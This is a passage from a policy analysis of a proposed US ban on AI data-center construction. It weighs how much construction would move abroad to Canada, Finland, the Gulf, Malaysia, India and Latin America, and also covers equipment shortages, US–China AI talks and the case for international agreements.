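A developer might also build smaller data centers, and *Resolved* predicts more of them under a federal ban. The bill might allow AI sites below 20 megawatts, depending on how regulators read "at scale".

### The same queues everywhere

The shortage of electrical equipment is the best argument that leakage would be low, at least under a short ban. Developers building abroad need much of the same equipment as those building in the US, and they order it from many of the same manufacturers.

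Gas turbines burn gas to drive a generator. Many developers install them on site because a grid connection can take years. Analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a large turbine (roughly 50 megawatts or more) now takes two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but they are getting scarcer too.

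**Transformers** lower the voltage of electricity from long-distance lines to a level that a building can use. In North America, large ones take more than two years on average to be delivered, and some take as long as five. Before the pandemic, delivery took one year. Manufacturers build each one to order, and there is a shortage of skilled workers.

**Memory** is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. Only three companies make most of it, and buyers in Malaysia and Texas alike depend on them.

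Suppose a ban begins in January 2027, and a developer with land in Ohio orders a large turbine that month for a site abroad. At the usual waiting time, the turbine would arrive in 2029 at the earliest. If the developer expected Congress to lift the ban after two years, the foreign site would be of little use, and it would make more sense to keep the Ohio land. The argument is weaker for a longer ban, and it fails wherever a site can draw on a grid with spare power and doesn't need its own turbines.

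### Equipment that a ban would free

The comparison with today's queues is flawed, since American developers are a large part of why those queues are long. If Congress stopped American construction, these developers would have turbines, transformers and chips on order that they could no longer use in the US. They could send the equipment to a foreign site or sell their place in the queue.

Chips would be the easiest equipment to redirect abroad. They usually arrive at the end of construction, so most unfinished campuses wouldn't have received theirs yet. They ship in servers that already include memory and work much the same in any country. Export licenses would be the main obstacle.

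Power equipment is harder to reuse abroad. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Saudi Arabia run their grids at 60 hertz, while Finland, India, Malaysia and the UAE use 50. The largest gas turbines come in separate versions for the two frequencies. Smaller ones are easier to adapt, and a site that makes all its own power can choose its frequency. A transformer built for an American substation may have the wrong voltages for a foreign one. Equipment freed by the ban would therefore tend to go to Canada and Mexico. Some would stay in the United States, because American utilities also want turbines and the bill doesn't stop them from building power plants.

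Suppose, as an invented example, that manufacturers can equip 10 gigawatts of data centers a year, 7 in the United States and 3 elsewhere. A US ban would free the equipment for 7 gigawatts. If American utilities bought enough of it for 2 gigawatts, and equipment for another 2 didn't suit any foreign site, the rest could equip 3 more gigawatts abroad, doubling foreign construction. Leakage could then reach 3 ÷ 7, or 43%.

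Worldwide shortages limit how many data centers can be built, and they would slow the first years of any relocation. But they can't by themselves keep relocation near zero, because the ban would remove the largest group of buyers and leave more supply for projects abroad. Shortages local to the host country, such as a lack of grid connections, wouldn't ease in this way.

### Where the leading developers train now

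The best-known campuses of the leading American developers are all in the United States. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Anthropic uses a very large Amazon cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana. xAI's Colossus, in Tennessee, has about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. Prometheus, Meta's first cluster of roughly a gigawatt, is in New Albany, Ohio, according to *Resolved*.

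Companies rarely disclose where a particular training run took place, so these locations are indirect evidence, and a run abroad could have gone unreported. But few foreign sites could have hosted one at the largest scale. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. In August 2026, Brookings still described the frontier data centers that Trump had agreed with Saudi Arabia and the UAE as something that might be "realized".

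The companies are starting to look abroad. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it was considering data centers around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States, and Alphabet, Google's parent, announced a $15 billion data-center plan in Malaysia the day after the midterms, as Sunnucks reported. A plan of that size must have been in preparation long before the vote, so little of it could be attributed to a later ban.

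Developers concentrated their data centers in the United States while it was open to them, often passing over places with cheaper power. That is evidence that they prefer Texas to Finland, but it is much weaker evidence that they would cancel projects rather than build in Finland if a ban ruled out Texas.

Frontier training is among the easiest work to move abroad, but it probably would not move first. A lab that lost a planned campus in Texas could start its next training run sooner by using American chips that now serve customers and sending some of those customers' requests abroad. This would work until a new model needed more chips than the existing American campuses could hold.

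## The view that only limits crossing borders can work

Some people who want AI restrained think the limits shouldn't stop at the US border. Those who mainly fear advanced AI want several countries to accept the same limit, while those who worry about the communities around data centers want companies to follow the same rules wherever they build.

### The case for an agreement between countries

Some people who fear dangerous AI models would welcome a worldwide ban but oppose a US-only one, because a dangerous model can do harm in any country. They also doubt that a construction ban would slow AI much. Purser, writing in Asterisk, called it a "double-bank shot" because Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back what AI models can do.

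Companies could weaken the ban by putting some of their compute in data centers abroad. Laboratories could also get more from the compute they already have by spending more on efficient training methods. A one-year freeze might then delay the most capable American models by only a few months, while Chinese laboratories carried on as before.

The usual model for limits that cross borders is nuclear arms control. Governments would have to agree on what to limit, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. A joint halt on large construction projects would be fairly easy to police because satellites can detect a gigawatt campus being built. A cap on the size of training runs would address the danger more directly, but from outside a building, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. Inspectors would need access to the site, or reliable records of who owns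 the chips and how they are being used.

Which countries would have to sign an agreement depends on its purpose. To keep American projects from moving abroad, it would need the likely hosts, such as Canada, Finland, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states. China matters less for this purpose because US export controls already make it a poor destination for those projects. A deal between the US and China alone would leave Malaysia free to host American data centers. An agreement meant to stop a rival from catching up would need to include China.

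An agreement among only some countries would still reduce leakage. In the earlier example, a ban blocks 10 gigawatts and developers build 3 additional gigawatts abroad. Suppose 2 of those 3 would go to Canada. If Canada refused them and developers built 1 of those 2 in Finland instead, leakage would fall from 30% to 20%.

### What a conditional promise is worth

Some AI company leaders say they would slow down if everyone else did. According to TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), the Sanders bill cites such statements in its support but leaves out the condition. The bill's ban would apply whatever other countries did.

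A promise like this costs a company nothing as long as nobody expects the others to stop. It may still be sincere. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a laboratory values a joint pause at 3 and a continued race at 2. Pausing alone is worth 0 to it, and continuing while its rival pauses is worth 2.5. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, the laboratory does better by pausing when

3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

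which means when p is above 80%. This laboratory wants a joint pause more than anything else, but it needs to be quite sure of its rival. Good inspections could give it that confidence.

Now suppose that continuing while the rival pauses is worth 4, because the laboratory would win the whole market. The condition becomes 3p > 4p + 2(1 − p), which no probability satisfies. This laboratory could also truthfully say that it prefers a joint pause to a race, since 3 is more than 2, but it would break the pause whenever it could. Inspections would deter it only if violations led to a penalty. The same reasoning applies to governments, and public statements don't reveal which case a company or government is in.

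The joint commitments companies have made so far concern supervision. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the White House announced limits construction or compute.

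### The case for going first

Other people with the same fears would support a US ban without waiting for other countries. One reason is that the US has a large lead in compute. Even in the near-worst case described earlier, China would need a little over two years to close that lead, so a one-year halt would use up only part of it.

A ban might also make later steps easier. Other governments would see that the country with the most to lose had been willing to stop, and a Congress that had halted construction for safety reasons might then restrict training too. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and that this "can't wait until 2027". Her words, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not make a pause depend on other countries.

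The bill may be useful as a threat even if it never passes. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on such limited regulation: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." Carson meant this more as a warning to the industry and the White House than as an endorsement of a ban. If they believe him, they have a reason to accept milder rules now.

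In the comments on Purser's article at Asterisk, one reader defended the bill as a way to build a coalition, arguing that people worried about the environment or the job market would hear about AI risk from someone who took their concerns seriously. Another reader complained that Purser had ignored the strongest version of the proposal, which opens with warnings about job loss and human extinction. Purser answered that Sanders's public statement began with electricity costs and the environment.

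Purser's main political worry is that a bill from the left could make AI safety partisan just when it needs support from both parties. She concedes that the bill might instead push Republicans to think harder about AI. Senator Hawley, a Republican, has called for a moratorium, but his condition concerns electricity prices, so his call is little evidence of whether the bill has won Republicans over on safety.

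The bill is badly designed as an opening offer to China because its conditions for ending the ban are all domestic. If China refused to stop building, the American ban would continue, and China would gain time without giving anything up. A law meant to start a negotiation could instead halt construction for a year and renew the halt only if China matched it.

The bill's export ban puts pressure on other countries. It might sway Canada or Malaysia, which depend on American chips, but it would have little effect on China, which already can't buy the best ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders even for the H200, an older Nvidia chip it can buy under license, because it is developing its own chips (Bloomberg's report in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Purser would rather use American control over chips to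 win cooperation on AI safety. She thinks that control is slowly weakening, and that the bill would waste it by pressing US labor and environmental priorities on "unwilling partners".

### Where the US–China talks stand

If a domestic limit has to wait for an international agreement, the nearest thing to a negotiation is the AI dialogue that President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two leaders agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The two sides set the next session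 for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

The subjects that officials and state media have named since September mostly concern how AI models behave:

- Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected talks on a shared scale for grading AI risks, on which incidents to report and how quickly, and on giving more countries a voice.
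- Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

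None of these subjects is a limit on compute or data centers. The two governments treat chips separately, as a dispute over export controls. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

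A joint limit on compute would be much harder to negotiate than a warning channel, because the United States has so much more compute than China. If both countries stopped adding chips today, the United States would keep its lead of about seven to one. To reach equal totals, American companies would have to switch off about six-sevenths of their compute or wait for China to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which would give it a reason to refuse a freeze. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be nearly all the relationship can support now, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

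The leaders' statements offer little more hope. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026), but this doesn't commit China to any limit. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

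A disaster could change this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking to VOA about military AI, predicted that deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But people who want an agreement to prevent a catastrophe can't rely on a catastrophe to bring it about.

Even the warning channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on which ones to pass on. This is a good reason to reject the strict view that every domestic limit must wait for a treaty, but it supports laws on reporting and inspection more than a construction ban. A government that can count its own chips and inspect its own laboratories can offer the other side access to those checks. A halt on construction wouldn't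 give it the ability to carry them out.

### Rules that follow the company

Rules for companies could take effect without waiting for a treaty, because so many of the companies are American. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects the backlash in states such as Maine with Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf. It argues that in both places technology companies wrongly assumed they could put off accountability indefinitely.

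The center wants companies to support enforceable minimum standards for every company on electricity prices, water use, jobs and other local concerns. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had made promises of this kind by April, but Amazon's cloud division and Google had not made equivalent ones. Local communities had no effective way to check whether a company was keeping its promises.

The center proposes a US federal law. An ordinary federal law would treat companies alike inside the United States but would not protect a town in Malaysia. To protect that town, Congress would have to make the duties apply to a company wherever it operates. It did this in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. Because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, a similar law on data centers could reach most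 of the industry without a treaty. It would also have to cover rented computing power, or an American company could avoid the standards by leasing space from a foreign owner.

Uniform standards would remove the incentive to move abroad to build more cheaply under weaker rules, but that incentive is probably small. Judging by the Carnegie study's figures, a standard that raised electricity prices by a tenth would cost a one-gigawatt site about $0.4 billion, while waiting out a one-year ban would cost $5.4 billion. Few developers would leave the country to save $0.4 billion, and a developer trying to avoid the cost of the ban could build in Finland and still meet every standard.

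## How much host countries could absorb, and how fast

Few foreign sites will have the land, permits and electricity for a large AI campus before 2029. Companies have announced tens of gigawatts of data centers in the likely host countries, but they have started building much less, and most of what they have started would go ahead even without a US ban.

A foreign campus that would have been built without US restrictions doesn't count as leakage. It also adds no spare room for blocked American projects unless it grows, opens sooner or would otherwise have lacked customers. To tell which deals are responses to the restrictions, it helps to know whether the company announced the project before they began, whether the site will serve nearby customers, and what reason the company gave. The first state freezes came in July and August 2026, so a project announced in 2025 can't be a response to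 them.

### Canada

Canada has larger announced plans than Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In June, York University researchers counted 213 data centers planned or under construction in Canada, according to CityNews' *Anthropic needs rapid growth to keep up spending* (2026). Their capacity would total 22.2 gigawatts, more than 14 times Canada's existing capacity. Almost 80% of the projects are in Alberta, which has cheap natural gas, a cold climate and a government that has courted American technology companies for years.

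The largest American project is Meta's. In July 2026 the company announced a one-gigawatt data center north of Edmonton for C$13 billion (about US$9.2 billion), and work has already started, according to CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026). Construction will take two to three years, according to Collins' *Meta announces its first data center in Canada* (2026).

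Getting full power will take longer. Pembina Pipeline, Meta's partner, plans to open a gas-fired power plant for the site in late 2030. Until then, Capital Power will supply 250 megawatts from its existing plants, according to The Standard's *Meta to build C$13 billion Alberta data center, its first in Canada*. Unless Meta finds another source, its one-gigawatt campus will run at a quarter of its capacity for the first year or more.

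Meta announced this site shortly before New York's freeze. A spokesperson said it had what Meta usually looks for, including a strong grid, available power and a supportive community (Expansión's *Meta invertirá 9,000 millones de dólares en su primer centro de datos* (2026)). Capital Power's chief executive, Avik Dey, said in September that several hyperscalers had been evaluating Alberta for about 18 months (TradingPedia's *Meta’s $13B Alberta Build Sparks Hyperscale Power Race* (2026)). They must have started in early 2025, well before Sanders called for a national freeze. The first gigawatt would therefore be built even without a ban. But Meta has designed the site to grow to 1.8 gigawatts, and the other 0.8 would be leakage if Meta built it because it couldn't build in Ohio.

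Anthropic's Canadian plans are more clearly linked to American opposition. On October 16 the company announced its first Canadian lease, for data-center capacity at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia (CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*). EverWind Fuels will own the 95-megawatt building and plans to finish it around the end of 2027. The Globe and Mail reported that Anthropic was also in talks to lease a planned 920-megawatt project northeast of Edmonton, due at about the same time.

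Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that most of its data centers are in the United States, which exposes it to moratoriums, other regulatory changes and power failures. It said it was expanding its international network to reduce these risks, according to a Dow Jones report in TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. This is the context for the phrase "reduce concentration risks", which Sunnucks quoted from the filing. Of the companies behind the large foreign deals, Anthropic has come closest to saying that American restrictions are a reason to build abroad.

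Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share filing, so the explanation deserves more weight than a press release. But companies also list even unlikely risks in these filings, and Anthropic gave this reason for its foreign expansion as a whole, not for one lease. Anthropic is also still committing far more money in the US. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists three agreements for sites in Texas and New York worth $94 billion in total, while the Nova Scotia building will cost EverWind C$8 billion, or about US$5.6 billion.

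The two Canadian projects also show that investment totals are a poor guide to size. Meta's project costs about US$9 million per megawatt and EverWind's about US$59 million, though the lower figure probably excludes most of the spending on chips. A $15 billion plan could be anywhere from about 250 to 1,600 megawatts, depending on what the company counted.

Grid connections are the main limit in Canada. In June 2025 the Alberta Electric System Operator, which runs the province's grid, set an interim limit of 1,200 megawatts on new large connections. Two campuses the size of Meta's would exceed it. Alberta lets developers avoid the limit by building their own power plants (Stephenson, 2026, *Meta to build C$13 billion Alberta data center, its first in Canada*). British Columbia announced in October 2025 that it would ration connections through a competition, with 300 megawatts for AI projects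 and 100 for other data centers every two years.

Alberta has plenty of gas for these plants. Meta's project will need about 150 million cubic feet a day, so ten gigawatts of similar projects would need about 1.5 billion. The province produces more than 10 billion a day. Turbines will be harder to get, though a US ban would free up some that developers had ordered for Texas or Ohio.

Canadian politics could become an obstacle too. Saskatchewan gives priority to Canadian-owned projects, such as the 1.2-gigawatt hub that the telecom company BCE is planning there. Greenpeace Canada responded to Meta's announcement by calling for a moratorium on very large data centers. Under the federal government's principles, data centers should bring "strategic value" to Canada and shouldn't raise Canadians' electricity costs, but the principles aren't binding, according to BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian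 province and territory is governing data centres*. The provinces make most of the decisions, and they might become less willing to accept American data centers as the number grows.

### Finland and the Google case

On September 9, 2026, Google announced that it would invest €13 billion in Finland, its largest single investment in Europe. Part of the money will go to data centers in Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala, with construction in 2027 and 2028 (ITPro's *Google announces €13 billion infrastructure build-out in burgeoning European data center hub*). The investment also covers clean energy and local partnerships (IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*, 2026).

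Five days later, President Trump posted that Google wanted to build in Finland "all because they are finding permitting too difficult in the United States" (The Tribune, *Trump not happy with Googles Finland AI plan*). If he were right, the project would be early evidence that US restrictions push data centers abroad.

Google gave other reasons for investing in Finland, citing the country's cold climate, which makes cooling cheaper, and its fairly cheap and stable nuclear, wind and hydroelectric power (izvestia.kiev.ua's *Google має намір інвестувати щонайменше 13 млрд євро у цифрову інфраструктуру Фінляндії*). The company described the sites as a foundation for AI in Finland and the rest of Europe (Gândul's *Google investește 13 miliarde de euro în AI din Finlanda*).

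Google might not want to criticize American regulators in public, so its explanation doesn't settle the matter. The timing of its Finnish investments is better evidence. Google bought a former paper mill at Hamina in 2009 and turned it into a data center. In November 2024 the forest owner Tornator sold land at Muhos and Kajaani to Google's Finnish project company, more than a year before Sanders first called for a national freeze. Slow American permitting may have made Google more willing to invest in Finland, but it can't be the whole reason. Most of this capacity would probably exist without a US ban.

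Permitting in Finland has also caused Google trouble. Less than a month after the announcement, the country's Supervisory Agency ordered the project company to stop work at Muhos and Kajaani, two of the four sites. Contractors had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without a mandatory environmental assessment, and Google admitted that it had "fallen short of our own high standards", according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026). Work can't resume until the assessments are complete, which often takes a year or more and could delay much of the construction planned for 2027.

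Other developers are also planning sites in Finland. Pure DC will spend €1.5 billion on a 110-megawatt campus that could grow beyond 550 megawatts, and Arcem plans a campus of up to 500 megawatts, according to Insider.gr's *«Τέξας της Ευρώπης» η Φινλανδία*. TikTok is planning a 150-megawatt data center at Kouvola. If Pure DC and Arcem build their campuses to full size, the three projects will total about 1.2 gigawatts.

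Higher taxes don't seem to have deterred Google, which announced its plan 18 months after the Finnish government decided to raise the electricity tax on data centers. The March 2025 decision was to raise the tax from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, and one investor, the trading firm XTX Markets, put its plans under review (Capacity's *Will Finland’s move to cut data centre tax breaks damage investment?*). For a one-gigawatt site running all year, the increase comes to about €190 million, less than 1% of what such a site could earn at the Carnegie study's prices.

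Power supply is a more serious limit. Finland uses only about 9.5 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 2 gigawatts of extra data centers would raise national demand by about a fifth. Google has agreed to buy half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant, or about 500 megawatts, from 2030 to 2049. The deal will help keep the plant open, but it won't give Finland more electricity. Google has also contracted 629 megawatts of onshore wind, which might average a little over 200 megawatts. A larger influx of data centers would need new power plants and lines. Finland also shares the Nordic power market with its neighbors.

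### The Gulf states

The largest single plan outside the United States is a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building the first major cluster there, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. OpenAI said at the time that the first 200 megawatts would start up in 2026. In late November 2026, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* still described the campus as planned.

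The UAE deal predates the proposals to restrict construction in the United States, and the US Commerce Department presented the campus partly as a base from which American companies could serve the region, so Stargate UAE belongs in the baseline. The campus's other four gigawatts are harder to classify. They have land and government support but will need customers, and a US ban could send customers there. Any capacity that the UAE built only because of the ban would be leakage.

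Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is aiming for more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2034. Its latest project with Nvidia, from October 2026, is for 84 megawatts. To reach its target, Humain would have to add about 750 megawatts a year, or nine projects of that size. Its plans have more to do with Saudi Arabia's ambitions than with American zoning disputes.

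Both countries have land, gas and money, and the UAE can build slightly faster than the United States. But a five-gigawatt campus running all year would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now.

The Gulf's main disadvantage is physical danger. Iran's drone attack on Amazon's data centers in March showed that commercial computing sites can become targets, and a five-gigawatt campus would be easy to find. At EverWind's cost per megawatt, a finished one-gigawatt site would be worth about $59 billion. Insuring all of it against war at the 5% rate that followed the attack would cost nearly $3 billion. If that premium covered one year, two years of coverage would cost more than waiting out a one-year US ban. Most owners would probably insure only part of the site, and prices will have changed since the attack.

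Investment in the region has continued despite the war. Humain expanded its partnership with Nvidia seven months after the attack. But American companies could instead train frontier models in Canada, where they would face no such threat. Renewed fighting during construction of the campus might also delay crews and equipment. The Gulf could therefore take anywhere from almost no data center capacity to several gigawatts in five years.

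### Malaysia, India and their neighbors

Google announced its $15 billion Malaysian plan on November 4, 2026, the day after the US midterms. The company will spend the money in 2027 and 2028 on new campuses in Selangor and Negeri Sembilan, and on energy, water and training (The Straits Times' *Google to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028*). Google's earlier activity in Malaysia suggests the plan was not simply a response to the election. It already had a campus operating in Selangor, part of a $2 billion investment announced in May 2024. It also disclosed a $160 million water project connected to the plan on November 2, the day before Americans voted, according to Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026).

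Ruth Porat, Google's president and chief investment officer, said the investment would give Malaysia computing capacity and add power and water as Google's operations grew there. She didn't mention American restrictions. Google may still have expected tighter rules at home, since New York and Texas had acted months earlier, but the existing campus and water project suggest most of the plan would have gone ahead anyway.

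Google also plans to add more than one gigawatt of clean energy capacity to Malaysia's grid, but that doesn't mean it is building a one-gigawatt data center. If most of the capacity is solar, it will average perhaps 200 megawatts over the year, because panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud.

Malaysia's announced projects total more than 6 gigawatts, according to *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры Малайзии* (2026). The country has more than half of the data-center capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, so it has contractors and suppliers that a new host would lack. Some of its sites serve Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If a US ban led American companies to outbid them for buildings, American computing would move to Malaysia without adding to the country's total capacity.

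Malaysia could speed up projects that it has already approved, but it has less room for a second wave of American campuses. In July the deputy prime minister told parliament that data centers would use a third of the country's energy by 2035. The government has begun to worry about supply, and it now approves new projects only after checking that there is enough electricity and water, according to Fakti.bg's *Google to Invest $15 Billion in Malaysia*. Chip shipments to Malaysia may also need US licenses.

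India is much larger and could eventually take more. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, which it described as gigawatt-scale. It plans to spend the money over five years, partly to serve India's many internet users, so this project also counts as baseline. India's tax holiday, which runs until 2047, could attract more projects. It applies to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centers in India, but an Indian company must own and operate the data centers. Google's project has already led to protests over water, and a developer coming from Texas would still have to find land and a reliable power supply.

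Thailand and Indonesia would probably take smaller amounts. Aaron Henry, who runs a communications firm in Thailand, expects the midterm results to speed up the search for sites in Asia. He told Sunnucks that the winners would be places that can deliver power, water and customer connections "on a predictable timeline".

### Latin America

Mexico has the best location in Latin America for serving American users, and its 60-hertz grid suits American equipment. Mexico's installed data-center capacity rose 142% between 2024 and 2026, mostly in Querétaro, a state northwest of Mexico City, according to The New Republic. In September 2025 the American developer CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in the area. CloudHQ leases out buildings and its tenants usually bring their own computers, so at Meta's cost per megawatt the campus might have a capacity of about half a gigawatt.

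The announcement came before the US state freezes, and Microsoft and Amazon were already investing in Querétaro. But Querétaro doesn't have much spare power. Residents and local reporters have linked the data centers to more frequent blackouts and limits on water use, although old infrastructure may also be to blame. A developer could bring its own turbines, but would then need a gas supply and permits for a power plant as well as for a data center.

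Brazil also runs its grid at 60 hertz and gets most of its electricity from renewable sources. A government proposal called REDATA would offer tax breaks to data centers that commit to clean energy and reserve 10% of their processing capacity for the Brazilian market. A 500-megawatt campus that took the tax breaks could use only 450 megawatts for foreign customers. The government introduced REDATA in September 2025, and lawmakers were still debating it in August 2026, which gives companies that need the tax breaks good reason to wait.

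Brazil's market for hyperscale data centers is also small. One forecast is that it will double between 2025 and 2030, to $6.46 billion. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $70 billion on data centers over the coming year.

Chile and Argentina are farther from American users and have 50-hertz grids. President José Antonio Kast, who took office in Chile in March 2026, favors deregulation, but in 2024 Indigenous leaders there compared a planned Google facility to plunder. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 megawatts in Argentina. Such letters usually don't oblige anyone to build, and this one predates the US freezes. Both countries could absorb significant data center capacity in five years, but probably not in two.

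### Foreign plans next to American ones

The table below compares announced plans in these countries with those in the United States. The middle column lists named projects that have a site and an owner or tenant. The last column includes many projects that nobody will build.

| Country | Main projects | Total announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 7.4 GW leased by large cloud companies in one quarter of 2025 | 633 GW |
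| Canada | Meta, 1 GW under construction; Anthropic, 95 MW leased | 22.2 GW |
| UAE | Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 5 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, 84 MW | Over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Malaysia | Google, $15 billion | Over 6 GW |
| Finland | Google, €13 billion, with two of four sites halted; Pure DC, 110 MW; TikTok, 150 MW | About 1.2 GW, not counting Google |
| India | Google, $15 billion, "gigawatt-scale" | At least 1 GW |
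| Mexico | CloudHQ, $4.8 billion | Perhaps 0.5 GW from this campus |
| Argentina | No firm project | Up to 0.5 GW |

The foreign plans come to about 42 gigawatts, or 7% of the American total. The foreign projects in the middle column with a size in megawatts add up to about 2.4 gigawatts, a third of what the cloud companies leased in the United States in a single quarter. Google's sites in Finland, Malaysia and India could double that foreign total or more. The lease figure, from the investment bank TD Cowen as reported in Castanet's *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects*, gives a better sense of scale than the plans because a company had signed for each megawatt.

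Companies may also be planning some foreign projects to gain bargaining power at home. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, told CityNews that companies that can't build abroad lose bargaining power with American utilities, states and communities. A company can gain some of that power just by announcing a foreign site. A national ban would end those negotiations, and the company would then have to decide whether it really wanted the foreign site.

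### How much could fit in two years and in five

If a ban started in January 2027 and blocked 10 gigawatts a year of data centers that companies would otherwise have finished, it would block 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and 50 by the end of 2031. The actual amount could be much higher if American construction keeps accelerating.

Little capacity could move abroad in the first two years, judging by the building times in the Carnegie study. A UAE site approved on the first day of the ban would begin operating in late 2028 and take another year to reach full capacity. Nearly all the capacity added by then would have to come from projects already under construction that could grow or open early. Canada probably has the most of these projects.

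Over five years, developers could plan new campuses, wait for turbines and build power plants. The limits would then be how many large projects a country could build at once and how long its voters put up with them. These estimates of additional capacity are rough judgments based on the projects and limits above:

| Hosts | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.5–1.5 GW | 3–8 GW |
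| Gulf states | 0–0.7 GW | 1–5 GW |
| Malaysia, India and neighbors | 0.3–1 GW | 3–8 GW |
| Finland and other Nordic countries | 0.1–0.4 GW | 1–2 GW |
| Latin America | 0.1–0.4 GW | 1–2 GW |
| **Total** | **1–4 GW** | **9–25 GW** |
| **Share of blocked US capacity** | **5–20%** | **18–50%** |

These are estimates of how much host countries could absorb if American companies wanted to move and could get licenses for their chips. Less construction would actually move abroad if many companies preferred to wait.

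The top of the five-year range, 25 gigawatts, would be hard to reach. At current shares of new AI compute, the rest of the world would add about 2.8 gigawatts a year if the United States added 10. Close to half of that may be in China, which leaves perhaps 1.5 gigawatts a year for all other countries combined. To add another 25 gigawatts over five years, those countries would have to build more than four times as fast as they otherwise would. Adding another 9 gigawatts would mean building a little over twice as fast, which seems more realistic.

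Several things could push the total outside the range. The largest uncertainty is how much of the 22 gigawatts of projects in Canada has a real site and a way to get power. If most of these projects are speculative, Canada might take only 1 or 2 extra gigawatts in five years. A long war could rule out the Gulf, and a stable peace could let the UAE fill its campus early. A few blackouts or sharp increases in electricity bills could lead host governments to freeze data center construction too.

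The total could be higher, because the range leaves out Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe, which already have large grids and many data centers. Long building times like Germany's might keep some of them from adding much quickly. But if each of those regions took an extra 1 or 2 gigawatts by 2031, all the host countries together could absorb more than half of the blocked capacity.

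The total also depends on how many developers expect the ban to last. A Canadian utility won't order turbines for an American customer that might leave in a year, and a lender won't finance a campus that could lose its tenant if Congress repeals the ban. Twenty-year leases like Anthropic's in Nova Scotia reduce that risk for the host, but a company that signs one has to keep paying after the ban ends.

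## What earlier freezes on data centers and bitcoin mining did

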